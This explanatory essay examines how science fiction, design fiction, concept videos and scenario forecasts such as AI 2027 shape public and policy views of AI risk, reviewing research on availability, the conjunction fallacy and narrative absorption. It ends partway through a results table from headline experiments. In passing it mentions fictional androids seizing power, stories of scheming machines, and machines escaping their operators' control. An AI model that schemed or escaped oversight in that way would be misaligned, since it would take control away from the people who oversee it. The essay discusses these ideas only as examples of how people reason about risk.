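# How fictional scenarios shape public and policy views of AI risk

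## What speculative scenarios are and what is claimed for and against them

A speculative scenario is a concrete account of a possible future, presented as a story, film, report or invented object. Novelists, film-makers, designers, technology companies, military planners and forecasters all produce them. Their aim may be to entertain, to sell a product, or to warn the public or a government about a danger while there is still time to act. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a common subject of such warnings. Supporters say scenarios help people anticipate harms, while critics say they make dramatic harms seem more likely than they are and draw attention away from less dramatic ones.

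A case from October 2026 shows how the dispute arises. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable", but many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. Days later, the cyber-policy researcher Sean Lawson (2026) replied in *The Day After 2*. He accepted that contingency planning is sensible, but argued that people in cybersecurity had followed the same script for thirty years and that news media treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat.

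### The forms and what their makers ask of an audience

Science fiction requires very little belief from its audience. Boyle (2026), in *Get a reality check on ‘Blade Runner’ and other AI visions*, describes the premise of the series *Blade Runner 2099*, in which androids have rebelled, taken charge, and now hunt down rogue humans. Viewers need to go along with this premise while they watch, but they don't have to judge how likely it is. In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (2026), the writer James Yu quotes the novelist Ursula Le Guin's similar view that science fiction "is not predictive; it is descriptive".

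A design fiction is an invented product, document or film from a possible future, made to start a discussion of that future. The novelist Bruce Sterling, on a page from Near Future Laboratory (2025), credits the designer Julian Bleecker with inventing the term. Bleecker describes it in Near Future Laboratory's *Design Fiction* (2009) as "making things that tell stories". Sterling defined it more strictly in an interview with Slate (2012), as "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". A diegetic prototype is an object that works inside the world of a story, whether or not anyone has built it. Sterling's example is the tablet computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which came up decades later in the litigation between Apple and Samsung. He wants the audience to concentrate on what living with the object would be like, rather than on geopolitics or whole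 imaginary worlds. He also excludes hoaxes. Selling a metal bracelet as a cure for cancer is fraud, because the seller wants buyers to believe that it works now.

Concept videos are short films that show a technology that does not yet exist as if it were in use. Wong and Mulligan (2016), in *When a Product Is Still Fictional*, treat them as a kind of design fiction, with the important difference that the company usually means to sell some version of the product. They examined Google's April 2012 video for Glass, a head-worn display. It follows a day in New York entirely through one wearer's eyes. The device never appears on screen, and nobody else in the film has one. Such videos encourage viewers to want the product, or at least to get used to the idea of it. Wong and Mulligan call an outlook "anticipatory" when it foresees one particular future, and "speculative" when it acknowledges several.

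A scenario forecast is a dated story of the future, presented as a serious estimate of what could happen. *AI 2027*, for example, presents its story as a "best guess". This demands much more of readers, who have to decide whether they agree and, if not, where the reasoning fails.

In scenario planning, the audience takes part by working through several different futures and testing whether a decision would work in each, without assuming that any one of them will happen. OpenAI's account of its own exercises fits this description.

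These forms overlap. Wong and Khovanskaya, in *Speculative Design in HCI*, a chapter on the field of human-computer interaction, argue that critical speculative design succeeded in that field because it was so compatible with conventional corporate speculation, including concept videos and scenario planning. An audience may also ignore the terms on which a scenario was offered. A company's staff can rehearse a blackout as one possibility among many, and a newspaper reader can conclude that the company expects one. So evidence about one form does not automatically apply to another. For example, an experiment with film clips has little bearing on whether a planning workshop helps its participants.

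### The claim that scenarios improve foresight

Foresight is the ability to identify possible developments in time to act. It covers breadth, meaning how many developments people notice, and accuracy, meaning how well they judge the likelihood of each. A team that used to list ten ways for a product to fail and now lists thirty has gained breadth, even if it misjudges the odds of every one. A manager who lowers an estimate from 50% to 5% for good reasons has gained accuracy without thinking of anything new. Greater breadth can also reduce accuracy, if people overrate a possibility after hearing it described vividly.

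Ed Finn, founding director of the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, is a prominent advocate of fiction in policy work. *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, contains his fullest argument. Finn argues that a policy paper can leave an invention as a concept, whereas a storyteller has to decide who owns it, who pays for it, who maintains it and what happens when someone has an accident with it. He calls this "speculative specificity", and says it pushes writers and readers to consider indirect consequences, such as the traffic jams that cars cause. Finn expects fiction to help people doing policy work anticipate better and to widen public engagement. Wider public engagement is also an aim of anticipatory governance, the effort to build the capacity to examine and steer a technology early.

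Finn's claim is mostly about breadth. He calls the role of science fiction "not predictive, but exploratory" and admits to "a zillion misses" for every success. *Star Trek*, for example, had the pocket communicator but mostly missed social media, disinformation and spam. A poor record of prediction therefore does little to weaken his claim. It would weaken the case made in *AI 2027* more, because *AI 2027* says that writing out the whole picture both raises questions the writers had not considered and leads them to revise how likely they think a possibility is.

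Finn's evidence is suggestive but thin. The legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote that a story by Paolo Bacigalupi had revealed a connection in robotics law that had never occurred to him. The story did help Calo notice more, but a good seminar might have done the same. Finn also cites research by Manjana Milkoreit, who found that experts in the UN climate negotiations had a very limited capacity to imagine possible climate futures. This shows that the experts needed help imagining those futures, but not that stories provide it.

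The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also objected directly to the breadth claim in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, arguing that borrowed fiction narrows thought. He explained this using bits of evidence, each of which halves the field of possibilities. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has jumped to a claim so specific that it would take about 98 bits of evidence just to make it worth considering. In his view, that person has skipped the work of choosing which possibilities to examine. He thought the worst effect of using other authors' imaginations was that people stop using their own.

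Finn and Yudkowsky may both be right, since they are discussing different things. Yudkowsky is complaining about famous films that people half remember, while Finn recommends workshops in which engineers, social scientists and writers invent new futures together, preferably several.

Finn (2026) has since argued, in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, that stories about AI shape AI models because developers train the models on them. He also says that technology leaders have misread dystopian stories, and cites the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's reference to the film *Her* when introducing a new version of ChatGPT. The argument about training does not address whether stories make people better at foreseeing harm. The argument about misreading is a problem for supporters of warning stories, because a story fails as a warning if its audience sees it as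 something to aspire to.

### The claim that scenarios distort risk priorities

Risk priorities are the order in which people or governments rank risks for attention, money or law. A scenario could change that order by raising concern about the risk it depicts, lowering concern about other risks, or changing what governments do. Critics often claim all three effects together, though any of them can happen without the others. For example, Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) contends that dystopian films and novels encourage heavy-handed regulation based on hypothetical worst cases and draw attention away from more immediate issues.

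Yudkowsky proposes a mechanism by which fiction could raise concern. He observes that few people who watch the *Terminator* films believe them, but that viewers treat the films rather like a historical precedent and ask whether history will repeat itself. He writes, "The movie is not believed, but it is available." Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, accepts the mechanism but is more forgiving of it. He argues that human history contains few catastrophes of the relevant sort, so both experts and ordinary citizens draw on fictional ones. If he is right, people without these films would have very little to reason from, and their estimates might be no better.

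The distraction hypothesis holds that concern about a future AI catastrophe reduces concern about the harms AI causes now. Such a reduction needs its own evidence. Finn, despite his enthusiasm, accepts part of the hypothesis. He writes that killer robots and godlike machines still dominate the popular picture, and that people have lost sight of nearer problems such as software that sifts job candidates and loan applications. He recommends more stories about the near future. Survey design also matters. When people must choose their single greatest worry, a larger share can choose one risk only if a smaller share chooses the others, whereas if people rate each risk separately, every rating can go up.

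Government action can change without any shift in public opinion, and a poll of the general public would not detect efforts to influence legislators directly. According to Curi, the companies' planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives know that regulation cannot pass now, and they want to shape the policies that leaders will turn to after a first catastrophe. Lawson sees the exercises as close to marketing aimed at legislators, and adds that such appeals to fear often backfire.

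### When a rise in concern is a distortion

Greater concern about a risk is a distortion only if the earlier level of concern was more accurate. Suppose a film raises a viewer's estimate of the probability of a disaster from 5% to 10%. The new estimate is more accurate only if the true probability is above 7.5%, so knowing the size of the shift isn't enough to tell whether the film misled the viewer. Similarly, if concern about another risk falls, people may have overrated that risk to begin with.

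Nobody knows how large many AI risks really are. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* describes three groups with rival views of AI: people who emphasise catastrophe from very capable systems, accelerationists who want to unleash the technology, and critical scholars who focus on present harms. Each group starts from a different view, so it can call the others' concerns distorted. The subtitle of Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that stories of scheming machines reveal more about people than about language models. A reader who expects future systems to scheme would take the same stories as fair warning.

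Some critics agree that films mislead people but disagree about how. The Technology Liberation Front essay presents films as exaggerating the danger. Yudkowsky thinks they depict the wrong danger, with robot armies and a long struggle that humans might win. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that sudden extinction without warning "wouldn't be much fun to watch". If he is right, a lifetime of science fiction could leave people less worried than they ought to be.

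Researchers can check a belief against fact when an event has a known frequency or the date of a prediction has passed. They can also identify inconsistent beliefs without knowing the true figure, such as when someone rates a detailed chain of events as more likely than one of the events in it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people by chance to see a scenario or to join a comparison group, then compare the two groups' answers. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the scenario. The meaning of that effect depends on what the comparison group reads. If it reads nothing, the experiment measures the combined effect of the story and the information in it, whereas a dry report with the same facts isolates the effect of the storytelling. Most such experiments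 provide little evidence about whether the effect lasts or how strong it is amid everything else people see, and a change in questionnaire answers is weak evidence of an effect on legislation.

Survey correlations have the opposite strengths. A survey can cover thousands of people and the films they chose to watch over many years. But if keen viewers of science fiction are more worried about AI, the films may have worried them, worried people may like such films, or a third factor such as age or an interest in technology may explain both. Statistical adjustment helps only with third factors that the researchers measured.

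In a before-and-after study, researchers ask the same questions before and after an event, such as a film's release or a planning workshop. Without a comparison group, news from the same weeks could explain any change in the answers. Participants may also give the answer they think the organisers want. Workshops have a further problem, because people who volunteer may already be inclined to think broadly.

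Wong and Mulligan's study shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one film in real life. They read 137 articles about Glass and 33 about HoloLens, a Microsoft headset, from the period between each device's announcement and its first wider use. Worries about surveillance centered on Glass. Wong and Mulligan connect this with the companies' videos, since Google's showed a single wearer whose device was invisible, while Microsoft's showed several users from the outside. This is plausible, but the companies also had different reputations, and journalists in 2015 had already seen the argument over Glass. The study is good evidence of which concerns people voiced, but weaker evidence that the videos caused them.

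To test whether a scenario influenced a government decision, researchers usually use process tracing, which means following the decision through documents to see what caused it. They look for drafts, minutes, diaries and interviews showing that the decision-maker encountered the scenario before deciding, and then for signs that it changed something. A film title in a speech is weak evidence, since a speechwriter may have added it after the policy was settled. A memo that revises a plan the week after a screening is much stronger evidence. Researchers also have to rule out other causes, such as an intelligence report that arrived the same week. Even a convincing trace covers only one decision, so it can't show how often scenarios have such effects.

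Stories can be scored on how accurately they predicted events, but the results depend heavily on the scoring rules. Yu listed features of how AI actually developed and scored famous stories against them. Ted Chiang's 2010 novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* came top with 65 points, although it earned none for foreseeing that AI would make research discoveries. The exercise is informative about the stories, but Yu chose the features after the events, and with enough stories, some will match by luck. A stricter test would fix the claims in advance, attach probabilities to them, and include enough claims to check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about seven of every ten events given a 70% chance should happen.

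A single scenario rarely allows such a test. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggests treating *AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so somewhat slower progress would not by itself prove its authors wrong. Lawson notes that a 1996 study by the research organisation RAND imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks, but that in the present war such attacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses. This counts against anyone who treated the study as a forecast, but much less against planners who used it to test a decision. Warnings are also hard to score, because a government that heeds one may prevent the event and so make a successful warning look like a failed prediction.

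## Why a detailed story can seem more likely than it is

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge the chances of events that they cannot count or look up. Several of their findings are relevant to speculative scenarios because they identify ways a story can raise a reader's estimate of a danger. The experiments mostly concern things like letters, elections, illnesses and crimes, so finding out how far stories about AI have this effect requires experiments on those stories.

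### Examples that come easily to mind

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes the founding experiments on availability, the mechanism Yudkowsky uses to explain the influence of the *Terminator* films. The two psychologists asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place. But words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place, and 105 of them chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third.

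Ease of recall is usually a fair guide to frequency, as Tversky and Kahneman stressed, because people tend to remember frequent things better. Only eight consonants are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, so they had to choose the letters for their study carefully. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the study, from 2016, which found the same bias among about 2,900 people. The effect was about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call medium-sized.

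Another of the 1973 experiments more closely resembles news and film. People heard a list of 39 names, made up of 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. On average, they recalled 12.3 of the very famous names and 8.4 of the less famous ones. Of the 99 people who judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

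Tversky and Kahneman then extended the idea to events with no useful past record. Someone who wonders whether a couple will divorce may try to imagine a story that ends in divorce, and if a compelling one comes to mind, divorce seems probable. They added that many readers must have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seemed more likely after they saw a film about one. Critics of disaster films say much the same today. But Tversky and Kahneman were appealing to readers' own experience, and the experiments in their paper all dealt with countable quantities.

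It is also unclear whether people rely on the feeling of ease or on the number of examples they come up with. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked some people to recall six occasions when they were assertive and others to recall twelve. The people who recalled twelve had more examples but a harder task, and they rated themselves as less assertive, which suggests the feeling matters. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) disputes the whole line of research that followed. It argues that publication bias, the habit of publishing successful experiments and shelving failures, could fully explain 200 significant results, and that the only replication with a plan registered in advance fits this view. The criticism does not apply to the letter study, where people may have relied on how many words they could think of.

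The evidence that news coverage distorts people's estimates is weaker than textbooks suggest. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the yearly deaths from 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, and underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes, and that newspapers might be why. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed these data together with later German and Swiss studies. The media covered dramatic deaths disproportionately in all three countries, but people's estimates showed the same bias only in the American data. The three datasets combined were about seven times more probable if drama makes no difference to people's errors than if it does. Deaths among people's own acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did. Pachur suggests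 that people may discount examples they know from the media.

He adds that media coverage may still affect how concerned people are, even if it doesn't affect their estimates of frequency. His result is also hard to apply to a danger that has never happened. Nobody has acquaintances who died in an AI catastrophe, so people have no better examples to draw on than fictional ones.

### Picturing an event

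*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment in which 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election, shortly before it took place. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did. Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, and thought this was because the explanation creates causal links. Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the result, but imagining it had the same effect with or without an explanation.

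His second experiment, in which 93 students made predictions about a college football team, had a more mixed result. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season match. But imagining it did not change their predictions of the team's win-loss record, a less memorable outcome that ought to go with an invitation.

In 1982, W. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found that people who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers also told some homeowners about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits. About 47% of those who imagined them later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who were only told. Companies that make concept videos presumably hope for a similar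 effect. But the homeowners may have subscribed because imagining cable television made them want it more, not because it made subscribing seem more likely.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (a 2012 chapter first published as an article in 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Compared with students who only read the description, those who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the obscure symptoms thought they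 were less likely to.

If this result is reliable, a scenario about an abstract danger could backfire, because readers who try and fail to picture the danger may conclude that it won't happen. Writers would also have a reason to choose robots over subtler failures. However, the explanation relies on the feeling of ease, the part of the availability research most in doubt.

### Details that make a story more convincing

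A combination of two events can't be more probable than either event alone. The probability of A and B equals the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, and that second number is never above 1. People who judge the combination more probable than one of its events commit the conjunction fallacy.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

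One objection is that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by changing the wording to a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, and 57% of a new group still rated the combination higher. When they asked people which statement they would bet on, 56% chose the combination. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error. The error is common, but how common depends a good deal on the question and on who answers it. Offering money for correct answers helps slightly, with about 55% of people answering correctly when they stood to gain and 45% otherwise, pooled across experiments.

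Linda's description works by resemblance, but most scenarios rely on cause and effect, which Tversky and Kahneman also tested. They asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question instead paired one man's heart attack with the age of a different, unrelated man, only 29% made the error. Much of the error evidently came from the link between age and heart attacks.

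Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. The version with the motive is less probable, because he might have killed the employee for many other reasons. Novelists routinely add motives because characters without them are unconvincing.

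The experiment most relevant to scenarios took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of its 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. Students showed the same pattern when they estimated the probability of a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people. They gave 2.2% for such a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

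Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred than how likely both are to occur. A break in relations is fairly likely if Russia invades Poland, and this raises people's estimate for the whole story, even though the invasion itself is improbable.

In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky suggests that readers count how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. A reader's comment on another of his essays, *Burdensome Details*, defends the forecasters. It argues that those who read about an invasion of Poland had learned of a plausible route to a break in relations, which the others may not have thought of. On this view, the forecasters who didn't see the invasion mentioned gave too low an estimate because they failed to imagine it.

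This objection has some force because each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. At least one of the two averages must be wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. Tversky and Kahneman called such differences between groups "conjunction errors" and reserved "fallacy" for cases where people compare both statements directly and still get the order wrong.

Replications have had mixed results. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated a later study of the fallacy with 1,032 participants, using Linda and another character, James. They registered their plan in advance. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, the effect appeared for Linda but not for James. Adding detail to a scenario therefore may not make it seem more probable.

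### Breaking an event into cases

Listing the ways in which something could happen also raises its judged probability. Tversky and Derek Koehler set out an explanation in 1994, called support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, rather than the events themselves, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as against B is the support for A divided by the support for A and B together:

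P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose that "an accident at the plant" has a support of 2 and "no accident" has a support of 8. The judged probability of an accident is 2/10, or 20%. Now suppose the description changes from "an accident" to "a fire, a leak, an explosion or some other accident". The longer description brings more possibilities to mind, and their supports add up to 3. The judged probability rises to 3/11, or about 27%, although the event is the same.

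Tversky and Koehler tested this with causes of death in the United States. On average, people attributed 58% of deaths to natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. The estimate for unnatural causes rose from 32% as a single category to 53% as the sum of accident, homicide and other unnatural causes. More than nine in ten deaths were actually natural. Splitting up a category therefore raised the estimate whether it had been too low, as with natural causes, or already too high, as with unnatural causes.

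Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing untypical cases can lower the judged probability of a category. This fits what Sherman and colleagues found about hard-to-picture symptoms. A scenario-planning workshop that lists many routes to a disaster could therefore raise or lower participants' estimates, depending on which routes it lists. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has tested such exercises with political experts.

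### Absorption in a story

The experiments so far used descriptions of a sentence or two, or asked people to do the imagining themselves. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied full stories. They defined narrative transportation as absorption in a story, involving mental images, emotion and focused attention, and developed a questionnaire to measure it. In one story, a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. They then asked readers about beliefs the story might affect, including a judgement of risk (how common such violence is) and a view about policy (how much freedom psychiatric patients should have).

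In the first experiment, with 97 people, readers who were more absorbed in the story held beliefs closer to those it implied. In the second, with 69 people, absorbed readers found fewer "false notes" in the text. This suggests that they were less critical, although noticing few flaws may also make it easier to become absorbed. People who already believed that malls are dangerous might also have been more absorbed in the story.

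The last of the four experiments, with 258 people, addressed this problem by using reading instructions to change how absorbed people became. Reducing absorption weakened story-consistent beliefs. Green and Brock also found that labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. This suggests that a disclaimer at the start of a film may not be enough to limit its influence on beliefs, and that a scenario forecast may gain little persuasive power from being presented as a serious estimate.

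Later research broadly supports the link. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Riva Tukachinsky and Robert Tokunaga found an average correlation of 0.32 between transportation, or absorption in a story, and the beliefs and attitudes the story was meant to influence. Differences in transportation therefore account for roughly a tenth of the variation in those beliefs and attitudes (0.32 squared is about 0.10). The evidence that stories reduce counter-arguing is weaker. In 2020, Chelsea Ratcliff and Ye Sun compared stories with other kinds of message and found an average correlation of −0.13 between the use of a story and counter-arguing. Green and Appel (2024) say only that a story changes people "at least temporarily".

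### The arithmetic of chains and alternatives

Consider a scenario with ten steps, in which each step is 85% likely if the earlier ones have happened. Each step looks like a safe bet. The probability of the whole story is

0.85 × 0.85 × … (ten times) = 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

or about 20%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time and finds nothing to object to can easily come away thinking that the story will probably happen. An eleventh step of the same kind would reduce the figure to about 17%, although it might make the plot more satisfying.

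The result depends heavily on the estimate for each step. At 95% per step, the ten-step story has a probability of about 60%, and at 75% about 6%. Few people can tell whether a step in a story about new technology deserves 75% or 95%. Each figure is also the probability of a step once the earlier ones have happened. A critic who treats the steps as unconnected when multiplying will often get too low an answer, because one step happening can make the next more likely.

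A low probability for one story is compatible with a high probability for the kind of outcome it describes. Suppose there are fifty independent routes to a disaster, each with a 1% chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.99 multiplied by itself fifty times, which is about 0.61. The chance that at least one happens is therefore

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. A story that follows one of these routes is 99% likely to be wrong about that route, and yet the disaster has a substantial chance of occurring. Showing that this particular route is impossible would reduce the total by less than one percentage point. An improbable story can therefore illustrate a probable class of events.

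This defence only works if the routes are separate. If all fifty depend on the same condition, so that they happen together or not at all, the probability of disaster is 1%. A writer who says the details don't matter because things could go wrong in many other ways needs to name some of those ways and show that they don't share a weak assumption. For instance, fifty stories that all require a machine to escape its operators' control would offer much less support than fifty separate ones.

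People tend to misjudge both calculations. Tversky and Kahneman noted in 1983 that people who use scenarios to assess probabilities favour an outcome reached by a series of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. For example, the success of a careful plan is easier to picture than its failure, which could happen in many different ways. The same reader may therefore overestimate the chance of a detailed story of catastrophe and underestimate the chance of catastrophe in general. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible, and setting bounds on its probability. If someone has good reasons to give the ten-step story a 20% chance, for example, its ending must have a chance of at least 20%. However, they objected to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

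### How a vivid fear spreads

In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a fear can spread through a society, a process they called an availability cascade. Someone voices a concern and others repeat it. Each repetition makes the concern come to mind more easily and seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it.

Information and concern for reputation drive the process. A person who knows little about a danger reasonably takes other people's concern as a sign that it is real. But if those people were relying on the same original report, hearing it from ten of them is no better evidence than hearing it once. People who doubt the danger may also keep quiet, or even express concern, to avoid seeming callous, and their silence then looks like agreement. Kuran and Sunstein used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, politicians,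 companies and others who understand this and try to start a cascade.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a buried chemical dump. Publicity about the dump in 1978 led to an evacuation and helped bring about Superfund, the 1980 federal law on cleaning up toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the alarm had gone well beyond the scientific evidence of harm to residents, but they accepted that a cascade can draw attention to a real danger that people had ignored.

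Kuran and Sunstein's theory explains how a scenario could influence a government without persuading many people in private. Legislators respond to what people say, and people can change what they say to protect their reputation, even if their beliefs stay the same. Pachur's finding that estimates of deaths don't follow the news therefore doesn't refute the theory. But Kuran and Sunstein's evidence consists of case histories they chose because they thought the alarm was excessive, so it doesn't show how often the fear that spreads is justified.

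### Fiction as evidence, and risks nobody has pictured

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence applies some of this psychology to conversations about AI. He complains that films narrow the range of possibilities people consider, and he also makes the more basic point that stories don't use probability distributions. In his parody, a hero boards an alien spacecraft with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20% probability. No one could enjoy a novel written like this, so an author has to choose one weapon, and readers never learn how close the choice was.

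Films are also poor evidence about AI risk. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Studios would make films about robot revolts whether or not robots were likely to revolt, because audiences enjoy them, so the existence of these films should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. A story can still contain a good argument that deserves the reader's attention, but that argument would be just as good without the characters.

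Bostrom had described a related problem, "good-story bias", in 2002. If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories and dismiss dull ones as far-fetched. He recommended correcting for this by giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. He thought this would shift probability towards the existential risks that are hardest to turn into a story, and might even raise the total risk, so it would not necessarily make people less worried. Bostrom offered the bias as a reason to be suspicious of such intuitions, and did not measure how strong it is.

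The main reply to these warnings, based on the same research, is that people also neglect risks they have never pictured. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1973 that if no reasonable scenario comes to mind, people regard an event as impossible or highly unlikely. They cited the geographer Robert Kates, who studied how people on flood plains deal with the danger. Kates found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought they should worry about. A vivid story could have helped these people imagine a flood larger than any they had known and made their estimates more accurate.

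A 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein supports this. They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate what share of failures belonged to each branch. Some people saw a version with major branches missing. They should have assigned all the failures from those branches to "all other problems", but they assigned only a small part of them there. Even people who knew a fair amount about cars did not notice how much the diagram left out.

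The reply shows that a scenario can correct an estimate that is too low, but a single striking scenario may not be a good remedy for neglect. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that once people have produced one compelling scenario, they may find it harder to think of others, particularly ones that end differently. A manager who has just watched a film about a burst dam may prepare for a dam failure and overlook the risk of flooding from weeks of steady rain.

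## Do warnings of AI catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms?

According to the distraction hypothesis, warnings of AI catastrophe lead people and governments to neglect the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, faked images and lost privacy.

The argument that warnings of AI catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms became prominent in 2023. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The journal Nature replied in June with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story is being used to hijack attention". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that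 reports from corporate AI labs "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

Most of these critics asserted the effect without explaining how it would work, but Blake Richards and three co-authors proposed a mechanism in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focused on the same issue.

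Even if attention is limited, warnings of catastrophe may draw it away from subjects other than AI's present harms. Someone who starts reading about rogue AI may read less about house prices but just as much about biased software. Alarm about one fault in a technology can also make people more wary of its other faults. To support the crowding-out hypothesis, researchers would have to show that people who encounter warnings of catastrophe become less concerned about present harms than they would otherwise be.

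### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this question directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody could take part twice.

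Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

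Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first study they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause the problem or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study included all three measures.

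The table shows how the ratings of people who read the catastrophe headlines differed from those of the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this figure is below 0.05.

| Rating | Scale | Study | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
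|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
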